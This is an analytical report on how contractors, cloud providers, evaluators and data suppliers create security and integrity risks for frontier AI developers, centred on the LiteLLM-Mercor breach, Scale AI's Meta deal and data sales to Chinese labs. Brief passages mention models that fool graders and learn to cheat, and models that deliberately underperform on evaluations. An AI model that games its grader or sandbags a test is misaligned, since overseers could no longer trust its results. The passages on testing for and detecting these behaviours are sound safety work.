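# Contractors, Consultants and Vendors as an Integrity Risk for Frontier AI Developers

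## Who works for frontier AI developers from outside, and what they can reach

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They rely on many outside firms and people. Data firms sell them training material, cloud companies rent them computers, and software companies manage their logins and customer records. Outside specialists test their security by trying to break into their systems, and also test their models for dangerous abilities. All of these outsiders count as third parties, from a multinational cloud company to a doctor who rates chatbot answers part-time.

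A model's weights are the most valuable thing a third party might reach. They are the very long list of numbers that makes up a language model, which training adjusts to improve the model's output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers also need to protect unreleased models, training methods, customer data and internal evidence on how dangerous a model might be.

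The word "integrity" has two senses here. Security engineers say systems and data have integrity when outsiders cannot tamper with them. Auditors use the word for people who report truthfully what they did and found, even when the client would rather hear something else. A firm can have one kind of integrity without the other. For example, an evaluator with excellent computer security can still soften a finding, and a leaked password at a data firm puts a developer's systems at risk even if everyone at the firm is honest.

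### Data suppliers and their workers

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a sentence but is a poor assistant, and developers need people to improve it. Some workers read two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the main model's weights to make it more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Other workers write complete solutions for the model to imitate.

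A newer product is the practice environment for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, describe environments that give the model a task and a set of actions. For example, the model might get a copy of Excel and an instruction to build a table of revenue by region. It makes many attempts, and a grader, usually a program or another model with a marking scheme, scores each one. The developer uses the scores to update the weights so that successful strategies become more likely. The interviewees worried most about graders that the model can fool, because rewarding the model for cheating teaches it to cheat. Most put the price of a single task between $200 and $2,000. One mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack.

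Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing sell both human-made data and environments. Mercor is the best documented of the four. Its chief executive, Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that its network has more than five million experts and that the company is valued at $20 billion. Far fewer people work for it at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. These contractors are gig workers, not staff. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says such workers include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees working extra hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

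A supplier needs the developer's task instructions, and its workers need accounts on the platform that hosts the tasks. Raters also see answers from the model in training, which may be months from release. The instructions are themselves sensitive because they reveal roughly what the next model should be good at. Barber and Denain found that keeping training priorities confidential is one reason developers build some environments themselves. Suppliers may not know exactly how developers use their work, though. One founder told Barber and Denain it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used the firm's environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing examples for models to imitate.

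Many of these firms are shared suppliers that serve several rival developers, so a single failure at one firm can reach all of its customers. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, says Surge has worked on both Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Two people with knowledge of Mercor's plans told the same outlet that it also wants Chinese model developers as clients (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, which encourages sharing. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's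 business because of a breach.

According to The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, individual teams or even individual researchers at some developers sign their own contracts with data firms, while OpenAI manages these relationships through a central data team. The smaller contracts range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions. Buying this way lets researchers try many start-ups quickly, but it probably also makes it harder for a security department to know which outsiders hold what.

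In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimates that spending with data vendors is roughly $7 billion a year, excluding what developers spend on their own data teams. This is one commentator's figure, but the revenues of individual suppliers make it plausible. Scale AI alone took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Information found in Mercor's financial documents that the company's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, and that about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Public figures for the share of contractors in the developers' own workforces are scarce, so supplier payrolls like Mercor's are the best available indication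 of how many outsiders take part.

### Cloud and inference providers

Developers still spend less on data than on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is more than the estimate above for all data vendors in a full year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's future commitments at roughly $800 billion.

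Much of this money goes to companies that rent out computing capacity or chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, traces several of the deals through other companies' filings. SpaceX rents capacity in two clusters of data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, has a multi-year deal reportedly worth $6.8 billion. A separate financing company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, so a chip's designer, its legal owner and the operator of the data centre that houses it can be three different businesses.

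A cloud provider has more access than any data supplier. A model can run only where its weights are, so the weights have to be on the provider's machines during training and during inference, when the finished model answers customers' questions. Some companies sell inference as a service, running a developer's model for their own customers. Encryption and strict access rules can limit what the provider's employees see, but the provider still controls the hardware, the building and the staff who enter it.

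### Software vendors and security consultants

Like any large company, a frontier developer relies on outside software. Vendors supply its login system, code storage, customer-support desk and analytics tools that track who uses which product. Some vendors receive data directly, such as customers' names, email addresses and records of use. Others hold a key, a long password that one program uses to identify itself to another, which lets them read or change things inside the developer's own systems. The developer also runs free software components on its machines, without payment or a contract. An intruder who cannot get into the developer's systems may find it easier to compromise one of these products first and wait for the developer to install the next update, which is called a supply-chain attack.

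Developers pay security consultants to attempt authorized break-ins, investigate real ones and certify that protective measures work. The consultants need test accounts and network diagrams to do this, and they finish with a list of unfixed weaknesses that an attacker could use to break in.

### Evaluators and red teams

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it deceives its supervisors. Red teams act as attackers and try to get a model to break its rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is the fullest account of what a developer gives outside testers. Outside organisations tested GPT-5 on long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. OpenAI's outside testers have included METR, which measures how long a task a model can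 complete, and Irregular, a security firm whose own test environment has since failed.

OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before release. Some also received "helpful-only" versions, which answer even harmful requests, because testers learn little about what a model knows about a pathogen if it refuses to discuss it. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, to look for signs of deliberate underperformance that the final answer might not reveal. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI gave outsiders internal evidence and asked them to review its methods and results over several weeks. It did not ask them to repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the large developers have the infrastructure to run them.

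In return, outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpt it published goes further on paper, requiring its written approval for research publications without limiting the grounds for refusal. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result.

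Embedded evaluators work inside the developer and have even deeper access, close to that of senior staff. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept them without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

### Why developers use outsiders at all

The most obvious reason developers hire outside firms is that they need more workers. SemiAnalysis notes that copying existing websites for models to practice on is rote engineering that would slow a developer's own staff, and a founder who spoke to Barber and Denain summed up the appeal of the big data firms as "they have the guys". Developers also need outside expertise, because no AI company employs enough tax lawyers, radiologists and virologists to write and mark problems in every field its models cover.

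Developers are moving some of this work back inside, with Barber and Denain reporting "substantially more in-housing" of environment building, which saves the supplier's margin and keeps training plans private. In-housing partly remedies the risks of outsourcing data work, but it can't replace outside evaluation, which is useful because the evaluator is an outsider. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release has an obvious interest in finding its own model safe, so checks by its own employees, however honest, leave room for doubt. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it describes outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation". Shutting third parties out would therefore protect secrets but remove the only scrutiny that the public has much reason to believe.

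### Two ways a third party can fail

One kind of failure happens through an access path, a chain of accounts, keys, machines or people that lets an outsider reach a protected asset. For example, an intruder might steal a contractor's password, sign in to the data supplier's platform, find a key that an engineer left in a shared document, and use it to open a folder at the developer. Neither the contractor nor the engineer has lied or taken a bribe, so the remedies are mostly technical, such as issuing fewer keys, narrowing permissions and setting accounts to expire.

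The other is a conflict of interest, in which the third party gains from something other than doing the job honestly for the client or the public. Scale AI became the standard example in June 2025. *How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale and that Meta's rivals cut ties with the company. According to SemiAnalysis, they did so to keep Meta from seeing which data they wanted most. Scale needed the same access for its work as before, but its part-owner now stood to gain from misusing it, and better passwords don't remove that incentive. An evaluator that hopes for another contract from the developer whose model it is judging also has a conflict of interest, even if no secrets are stolen.

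Conflicts of interest cause harm because of the principal-agent problem, in which a client (the principal) cannot see how well the person it hired (the agent) did the job. Say a developer pays a specialist $1,000 to write a chemistry problem, and the specialist has a chatbot write it in two minutes. The developer receives a file that looks the same as if the specialist had written it. A researcher who oversees such work asked Barber and Denain, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?"

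Developers can detect faulty data from suppliers, but they tend to do so late. Chinese model makers now run ablations, training with and without a batch of data and comparing the results, and they blacklist suppliers whose data proves poor, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the data industry. By then they have paid for computing as well as the data. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing for each task used in reinforcement learning. Even public material can have faults that are hard to spot. 虎嗅网 notes that when OpenAI checked 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, 59.4% had substantive defects.

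A client may never find out that a safety evaluation was done badly. Bad training data eventually shows up as a worse model, but an evaluator who tests a dangerous model carelessly can report the same finding of no dangerous capability as one who tests a safe model carefully.

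## How training secrets leave through shared data suppliers

In the spring of 2026, thieves hacked Mercor, a data supplier that several rival developers share. The attack began in a free tool that programmers use to check their software for security holes, and reached Mercor in two steps. The developers worried about their training methods, which Mercor's files contained as instructions to workers and marking schemes. Reports on the breach don't mention stolen model weights. Knowledge of training methods can also leave a supplier without a break-in, for instance when a developer's competitor buys part of the supplier, or when the supplier sells one customer something it learned to build for another.

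### The Mercor breach

LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in a single format. It has about 97 million downloads a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Its maintainers publish new versions on PyPI, the public repository from which Python projects download their components, often automatically.

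LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities, before each release. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) blame three weaknesses in their company's set-up. First, the build system did not "pin" Trivy to a fixed version that someone had checked, so it fetched whatever version was current. Second, every step of the build ran in one shared environment. Third, that environment held the passwords for publishing new versions. These passwords never expired, and any step could read them. The compromised scanner therefore had access to them, although it did not need them.

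On 24 March 2026, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen keys to upload a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, straight to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a programmer who read the public code would have found nothing wrong. According to The Next Web, the first version ran its hidden code when a program loaded the library, and the second ran it whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the code looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

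Sources disagree on how long the bad versions stayed available. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes. According to an alert from NHS Digital, the technology arm of England's health service, PyPI blocked them at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the upload. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, the group that first alerted PyPI, records that at 13:03 the project owner's account had closed the public bug report and hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the library before 16:00 that day to check their machines, so the longer window is the safer assumption. At the average download rate, LiteLLM would have been downloaded about 90,000 times in 40 minutes and about 400,000 times in three hours. Both figures are rough upper limits on downloads of the bad versions, because many of the downloads would have been of an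 older version.

Sources also disagree on the date of the malicious release. The Next Web gives 27 March and says the first lawsuit against Mercor does too. LiteLLM, whose record is the most direct, and NHS Digital both give 24 March. LiteLLM revised its public notice on 27 March, which may explain the later date.

Pinning, which means fixing the version of every software component, determined who avoided the bad code. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package does this, and the company says the package's users were unaffected. Others installed the bad code without choosing LiteLLM, because another tool they used downloaded it automatically. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, counts more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 software pipelines.

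The best-known precedent is the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Intruders altered the build process of the company's network-management program, Orion, so that SolarWinds itself signed and shipped a malicious update. The US government identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Around 18,000 customers installed the update, but the intruders then broke into only about a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. A supply-chain attack gives attackers far more openings than they can use, so they choose the targets worth the effort, and a firm that holds files from several frontier developers is an obvious choice.

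Mercor confirmed on 1 April that the attack had reached it. *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Smalley) and *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) quote essentially the same statement. In it, Mercor said that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM compromise, that its security team had moved promptly to contain the incident, and that outside forensic experts were investigating. Mercor did not say how much data it had lost or whose data it was, and it did not answer Nolan's questions about the thieves' claims.

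Those claims came from Lapsus$, an extortion gang. Nolan reports that the gang claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and that it published samples. The samples appeared to show Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Smalley reports the claim as hundreds of gigabytes. The Next Web writes that Mercor "found" a loss of about four terabytes, but attributes the details to court filings and the hackers: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Those parts add up to about four terabytes, but that shows only that the claim is internally consistent. The samples make it likely that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's internal data, but the total is the gang's own figure, and the gang was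 trying to auction the files.

It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got in, and Nolan could not establish how it had obtained the data. The simplest account is that a Mercor machine installed a compromised version of LiteLLM, the code sent Mercor's keys to TeamPCP, and TeamPCP passed them on. Researchers at the security firm Wiz believed the two groups had begun working together. But Lapsus$ is known for tricking employees into giving up their logins, so it may have got in that way instead.

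Mercor's customers reacted differently. Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely, according to Wired reporting cited by The Next Web, and later stopped doing business with it. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. The Next Web also mentions an investigation at Anthropic but says the company had not commented publicly on its exposure. Outsiders later reportedly used details from the breach to help find Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted.

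On 1 April Lisa Gill sued Mercor in a federal court in California on behalf of more than 40,000 people, alleging that weak security had exposed them to identity theft. At least six more class actions followed, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, which lists biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers among the exposed material. A worker who spoke to 虎嗅网 had to install monitoring software before starting at Mercor. The screenshots matter to developers too, because software that records a worker's screen to catch cheating may also keep a second copy of the client's task.

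Mercor's forensic findings don't appear to be public, so outsiders still can't tell which developers' methods leaked, if any did. The commercial damage is easier to judge. 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, puts Mercor's gross margin at 33% in the second quarter of 2026, which began on the day it confirmed the breach. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. That is twice its valuation before the breach. Losing Meta must have hurt, but other suppliers would not conclude from Mercor's case that a breach ruins a company, so customers who want better security will probably have to require it in their contracts.

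### What a marking scheme gives away

Training by trial and error is easiest where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program runs. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so, according to 虎嗅网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria for good work.

Suppose a developer wants a model to write good discharge letters for hospital patients. A doctor writes a rubric with three criteria: the letter warns about a dangerous drug interaction (5 points), gives the right dose (3 points), and uses words the patient will understand (2 points). A grading model scores each letter against the rubric. A letter that includes the warning and is easy to read but gets the dose wrong earns 7 of 10 points. Across thousands of such tasks, the rubrics define what the model learns to do. Anyone who has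 the questions and rubrics can use them to train a different model in the same way, without access to the first model's weights.

A supplier's order history may reveal even more. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how developers run experiments, find out what the model still can't do, and return to the supplier for data to fill the gap. The supplier's records therefore show where each customer's model was weak, what the customer tried, and which kinds of task the customer kept buying. A competitor could use these records to skip the experiments that failed.

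Training secrets can leak even when the client's name is hidden. The worker 虎嗅网 calls Katya never learned which company she was training a model for, and managers spoke only of "the client". In one project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and rubrics. In another, Katya judged a chatbot's real conversations for tone and for how well it followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. From those conversations alone, a competitor could guess that some developer was improving a chatbot for language learners in South-East Asia.

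Rubrics are also small. A two-page rubric takes up perhaps ten kilobytes as plain text, so one gigabyte would hold about 100,000 of them. The thieves said that about three-quarters of the data they took from Mercor was video and identity documents. The total size of the theft is therefore a poor measure of how many training secrets were taken, and a much smaller theft could have been worse for the developers.

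Results published by Mercor suggest that a fairly small amount of such material can make a large difference to an already capable model. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises a guide in which Mercor describes training a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists. On a separate test of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned, $200 to $2,000 a task, a training set of that size would cost between about $400,000 and $3.9 million. Mercor has good reason to publish its successes, though, and the guide doesn't show how much the gain carries over to other work.

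Copying the tasks also saves a lot of labour. Dagher writes that for one recent test suite, Mercor had 256 professionals, with an average of almost 13 years' experience, each spend five to ten days building simulated companies with internal files and working software. That is 1,280 to 2,560 days of expert time.

The gains from theft are limited. A rubric loses value once models can meet all its criteria, and a buyer still needs computing power and a good base model. A US developer that trained on stolen rubrics would also risk a trade secrets lawsuit, though this risk is smaller for a buyer beyond the reach of US courts.

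### The arithmetic of many suppliers

A developer may buy from dozens of outside firms, and each one adds a little risk. No reliable breach rate for data suppliers is public, so the 3% a year used here is purely illustrative. If a developer has 20 suppliers, each with a 3% chance of a breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance that all 20 get through the year safely is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 54%. The chance of at least one breach is the rest:

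1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

Over three years, the chance rises to about 84%. Cutting the number of suppliers from 20 to ten lowers the yearly chance to 26%, as does keeping all 20 and halving the risk at each. Dropping a supplier that a single research team hired for a small experiment may be cheaper than reducing the risk at every supplier.

Suppose three rival developers use one data supplier each, and every supplier has a 3% chance of being breached in a given year. If all three developers use the same supplier, there is a 3% chance that a single breach exposes all of them that year. If they use separate, independent suppliers, all three are exposed in the same year only if all three suppliers are breached, which has a probability of 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0027%. Sharing a supplier therefore makes simultaneous exposure about 1,100 times as likely.

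Yet each developer's own risk is 3% either way, so none of them becomes safer by leaving a shared supplier for an equally secure private one. Sharing even makes it less likely that any developer has its secrets stolen, because there is only one firm to break into. But a thief who does break in can compare the methods of several leading developers side by side. That harm falls on the industry as a whole, so an individual developer has little reason to pay extra to prevent it.

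The calculation for separate suppliers also assumes that their breaches are unrelated, and LiteLLM shows why that may be wrong. Suppose one percentage point of each supplier's 3% comes from a flaw in software that all three use, and that this flaw always leads to breaches at all three together. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Chance in one year | One shared supplier | Three independent suppliers | Three suppliers with common software |
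|---|---|---|---|
| A given developer is exposed | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| At least one of the three is exposed | 3% | 8.7% | 6.9% |
| All three are exposed | 3% | 0.0027% | 1.0% |

When separate suppliers run the same software, most of the protection that using separate suppliers seemed to offer is lost. A joint exposure becomes about 370 times as likely as it would be if the firms were independent. Developers that want independent suppliers therefore need to ask what software each supplier runs, as well as who the supplier is. They can also ask for the measures that LiteLLM introduced or announced plans for after the attack: pinned components, a waiting period before installing any new version, separate environments for each step of a build, and publishing keys that expire quickly.

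### Scale AI and Meta's money

In June 2025, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI (TBPN Digest, 2025), and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to a senior job at Meta. Rivals including OpenAI stopped using Scale. Buteau writes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that "neutrality is now part of the product", and cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, also planned to leave.

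Neither account says that Scale gave Meta anything that belonged to a client. The customers left because they could no longer rule it out. An executive who has spent years filling orders from OpenAI and Google knows roughly what they wanted and when, and takes that knowledge to a new employer without copying any files. A confidentiality agreement forbids using that knowledge, but a former client would find it very hard to prove that Meta had chosen a training project because of it.

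In the same month, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept confidential project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some contained instructions for improving the clients' chatbots. Scale said it would investigate, and it turned off public sharing. Public links are convenient when thousands of temporary workers need the same instructions at short notice, so a supplier that hires and drops people quickly will be tempted to use them.

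A foreign competitor could also buy a stake in a data supplier, as Meta did. ARI (2025), a US advocacy group, warns in a paper on data annotation that foreign investors could use stakes in American data firms to acquire trade secrets from leading AI developers, because the firms work closely with those developers. The paper describes a possibility, not a known case. Meta's purchase was so large that every client heard of it within days, but a small stake held through a fund might go unnoticed unless contracts require suppliers to disclose their owners.

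### Sales to Chinese developers

A supplier can also carry knowledge from one customer to another simply by selling to both. The fiercest dispute about this is over American suppliers with Chinese customers. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data entrepreneurs gave Forbes that figure based on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is second-hand. EconoTimes notes that it covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for practice environments. If it is right, it equals about 7% of the $7 billion that willdepue estimates for the whole market.

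The reported sales of individual firms account for only part of the estimated total. According to Roko's Basilisk, AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, and Mercor drew about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers. Mercor's revenue for the first half was $614 million, so its second-quarter sales to Chinese developers were less than $12 million. The rest of the total would have to come from other suppliers, unless the estimate is too high.

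ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology policy, published its own investigation on 11 November. According to EconoTimes, the investigation named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese developers, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and Invisible, but cautioned that the evidence varied by company. Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold practice environments for software engineering to Alibaba. The investigation did not establish that any supplier had sold environments for hacking or biology, though Roko's Basilisk mentions a Tencent request for data on cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

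It is harder to tell how much the purchases help. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments contributed a great deal to the models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited six organisations in 36 hours and came away with the impression that Chinese developers tend to build their reinforcement-learning data instead of buying it (*Notes from inside China's AI labs*, 2026). A tour that short can't reveal much about purchasing, and hosts may not volunteer that they buy from Americans. The two views are also compatible, since a developer that makes most of its data can still buy the hardest part.

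Mercor plans to expand this business. It intends to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information, and Roko's Basilisk reports that the company has hired a manager for the region.

### What the suppliers answer

The suppliers' simplest defence is that the sales are legal. Even Dagher, who wants to ban the sales, writes that virtually no laws govern these firms' dealings with Chinese AI companies.

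They also deny passing on anything that belongs to other clients. In early December the heads of Mercor and its competitor Micro1 quarrelled in public over the Chinese sales, and Scale's founder joined in the criticism of Mercor. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that Foody, Mercor's chief executive, confirmed that the company has Chinese clients, said they bring in under 1% of revenue, and denied that Mercor had helped anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Foody's figure is lower than the 2% in earlier reports, but it may reflect a different period. Foody has an obvious interest in the denial, but the accusers compete or have competed with Mercor for customers, and the published reports contain no proof that Mercor sold a client's files.

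Firms that serve competitors usually say that separate teams work for each client. Law firms and banks have long relied on such barriers, which stop an employee on one project from opening another project's files. They are less effective at containing what a supplier learns from its work. Suppose a supplier spends a year building accounting tasks for an American developer. The developer complains that its model keeps fooling the grader, and the supplier learns to write better graders. When the supplier later builds accounting tasks for a Chinese customer, it is unlikely to go back to writing worse graders. It has shared no files and may not have broken any contract, but a competitor now benefits from part of what the American developer paid to find out.

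Reuse makes the line even harder to draw. ChinaTalk found that vendors may adapt environments for new buyers, and Forbes described standard datasets that a supplier can offer to several customers, which may save Chinese developers some of the time they spend testing training approaches. A developer that buys a non-exclusive product, at a quarter or a fifth of the exclusive price, has agreed that the supplier can sell it to others, but not necessarily that the supplier can include the developer's own corrections.

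### The case for restricting the sales

Dagher's argument is about national advantage more than client confidentiality. High-quality training data is scarce and hard to make, four US companies control more than 75% of the market by one industry count, and China's data industry is weak. A Chinese developer that couldn't buy from these companies would have to use its scarce computing power and labour to make the data. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China for similar reasons, and Dagher sees no sense in restricting chips while still selling training data.

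Since 2025, the Justice Department's Data Security Program has barred or restricted bulk sales of Americans' personal data, such as location records and genetic data, to Chinese buyers. It doesn't cover most rubrics and practice environments, because they don't relate to an individual. Dagher wants the president to extend the program to them by executive order. Suppliers could then not sell to listed Chinese AI developers, and before selling to anyone else they would have to find out who owns the customer and what it plans to train. The rule would apply only to data that a supplier makes to a customer's specification, not to public datasets, partly to respect free speech and partly because US law exempts "informational materials" from the emergency powers that authorize the program.

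Enforcement may be relatively easy because a data supplier has a handful of large customers and knows them well, whereas a chatbot company can't investigate millions of users. Tens of thousands of contractors also see the work, and under existing law, people who report violations receive 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Dagher concedes that some data would still get through, as smuggled chips do, but argues that raising the cost of obtaining it is worthwhile.

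The weakest point is the exemption for anything other than custom work. A supplier could build a standard product, offer it to every customer, and argue that it isn't a service made to order. The regulator would then have to decide how much adaptation makes a standard product custom. The ban's benefit also depends on how Chinese developers get their data, which is disputed. If they make most of it themselves, as Lambert's visit suggests, a ban would cost American suppliers little and barely slow Chinese developers. If they really do spend $500 million a year buying data, a ban would hurt more at first, but it would also give Chinese data firms a large group of customers with no alternative.

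Some politicians want to use the government's buying power instead. Representative Michael McCaul, a former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned suppliers that they must stop working for China if they want US government contracts. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported his warning in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), stressing how little of one supplier's revenue comes from China. McCaul's approach needs no new law and would work best on suppliers that already sell to the Pentagon. In October, *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covered another report warning that the sales endanger national security.

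None of these measures would have helped OpenAI or Google when Meta bought into Scale, because Meta is an American company. Developers have to rely on contracts to protect themselves from domestic rivals. They can require a supplier to tell them when its ownership changes, forbid it to reuse their rubrics and corrections, and make it delete their files when a project ends. Deletion doesn't erase what the supplier's staff remember, but it helps protect the files from thieves as well as competitors.

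## Fraud and tampering in purchased training data

A supplier can harm a developer without leaking any secrets by delivering false work. The motive is usually money, as when someone charges for a task that nobody did or steers an order to a friend's company. Much more rarely, someone wants to sabotage the model. Economists and fraud investigators have studied cheating for financial gain for decades, and many of their findings apply to data. Research on sabotaging language models is newer and consists mostly of experiments.

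### Four ways to cheat a buyer

In a kickback scheme, a supplier secretly rewards one of the customer's employees for placing an order, and usually recovers the cost by raising the price. A researcher who chooses among data start-ups could accept cash, an advisory fee, the promise of a job, or shares. Shares could be worth a lot because investors sometimes value a data company at many times its revenue. Mercor's valuation of $20 billion, for example, is about 16 times its annualized revenue in early 2026. If investors valued a small start-up at the same multiple, an order worth $1 million a year would add about $16 million to its value, and a researcher who secretly owned 0.5% of it would gain about $80,000.

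In bid rigging, suppliers that should compete agree on who will win, and the others deliberately bid too high. An insider can also rig a contest by writing requirements that only one firm can meet. If a developer picks its supplier through a trial batch, the insider could show the favourite the tasks in advance. The favourite would then put its best people on them, and the trial would be a poor guide to later batches.

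A dishonest seller can also substitute inferior goods. A developer might pay for radiologists and get medical students, or pay for new physics problems and get reworded textbook exercises. The seller can also send false invoices for work nobody did, such as hours nobody worked or tasks it has already delivered once. Duplicate tasks are fairly easy to catch because a program can compare each new task with all the old ones, but hours are harder to check because the developer rarely sees anyone working.

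A supplier can substitute goods or inflate an invoice on its own, but a kickback requires a dishonest employee at the developer. Developers therefore need controls on their own staff as well as on deliveries.

### What studies of fraud and waste found

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, in which people misused their jobs to defraud their employers. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud lasted a year before anyone detected it.

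Corruption, which in ACFE's classification includes kickbacks, bid rigging and conflicts of interest, occurred in 45% of all cases, 64% of those at technology companies and 83% of those where the main culprit worked in purchasing. The last figure suggests that dishonest purchasing staff usually cheat through their dealings with suppliers. These are shares of known frauds, so they don't show how common fraud is in either group.

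Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Just over half of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors. ACFE also found that organisations with surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 at those without, and that their frauds lasted eight months instead of 16. But organisations that carry out surprise audits are probably better run in other ways, so the audits may explain only part of the difference.

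An experiment can separate the effect of audits from the effect of good management. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with about $8,800 of public money. Government auditors normally inspected about 4% of such projects. A lottery selected 283 villages to be told, before construction began, that auditors would certainly come and read out their findings at an open village meeting.

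To find out how much money had disappeared, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost, item by item, with the spending each village reported. The engineers also built test roads to measure how much material honest builders lose.

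On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain cut the missing share by about eight percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 28% to 20%. The savings made the audits cost-effective.

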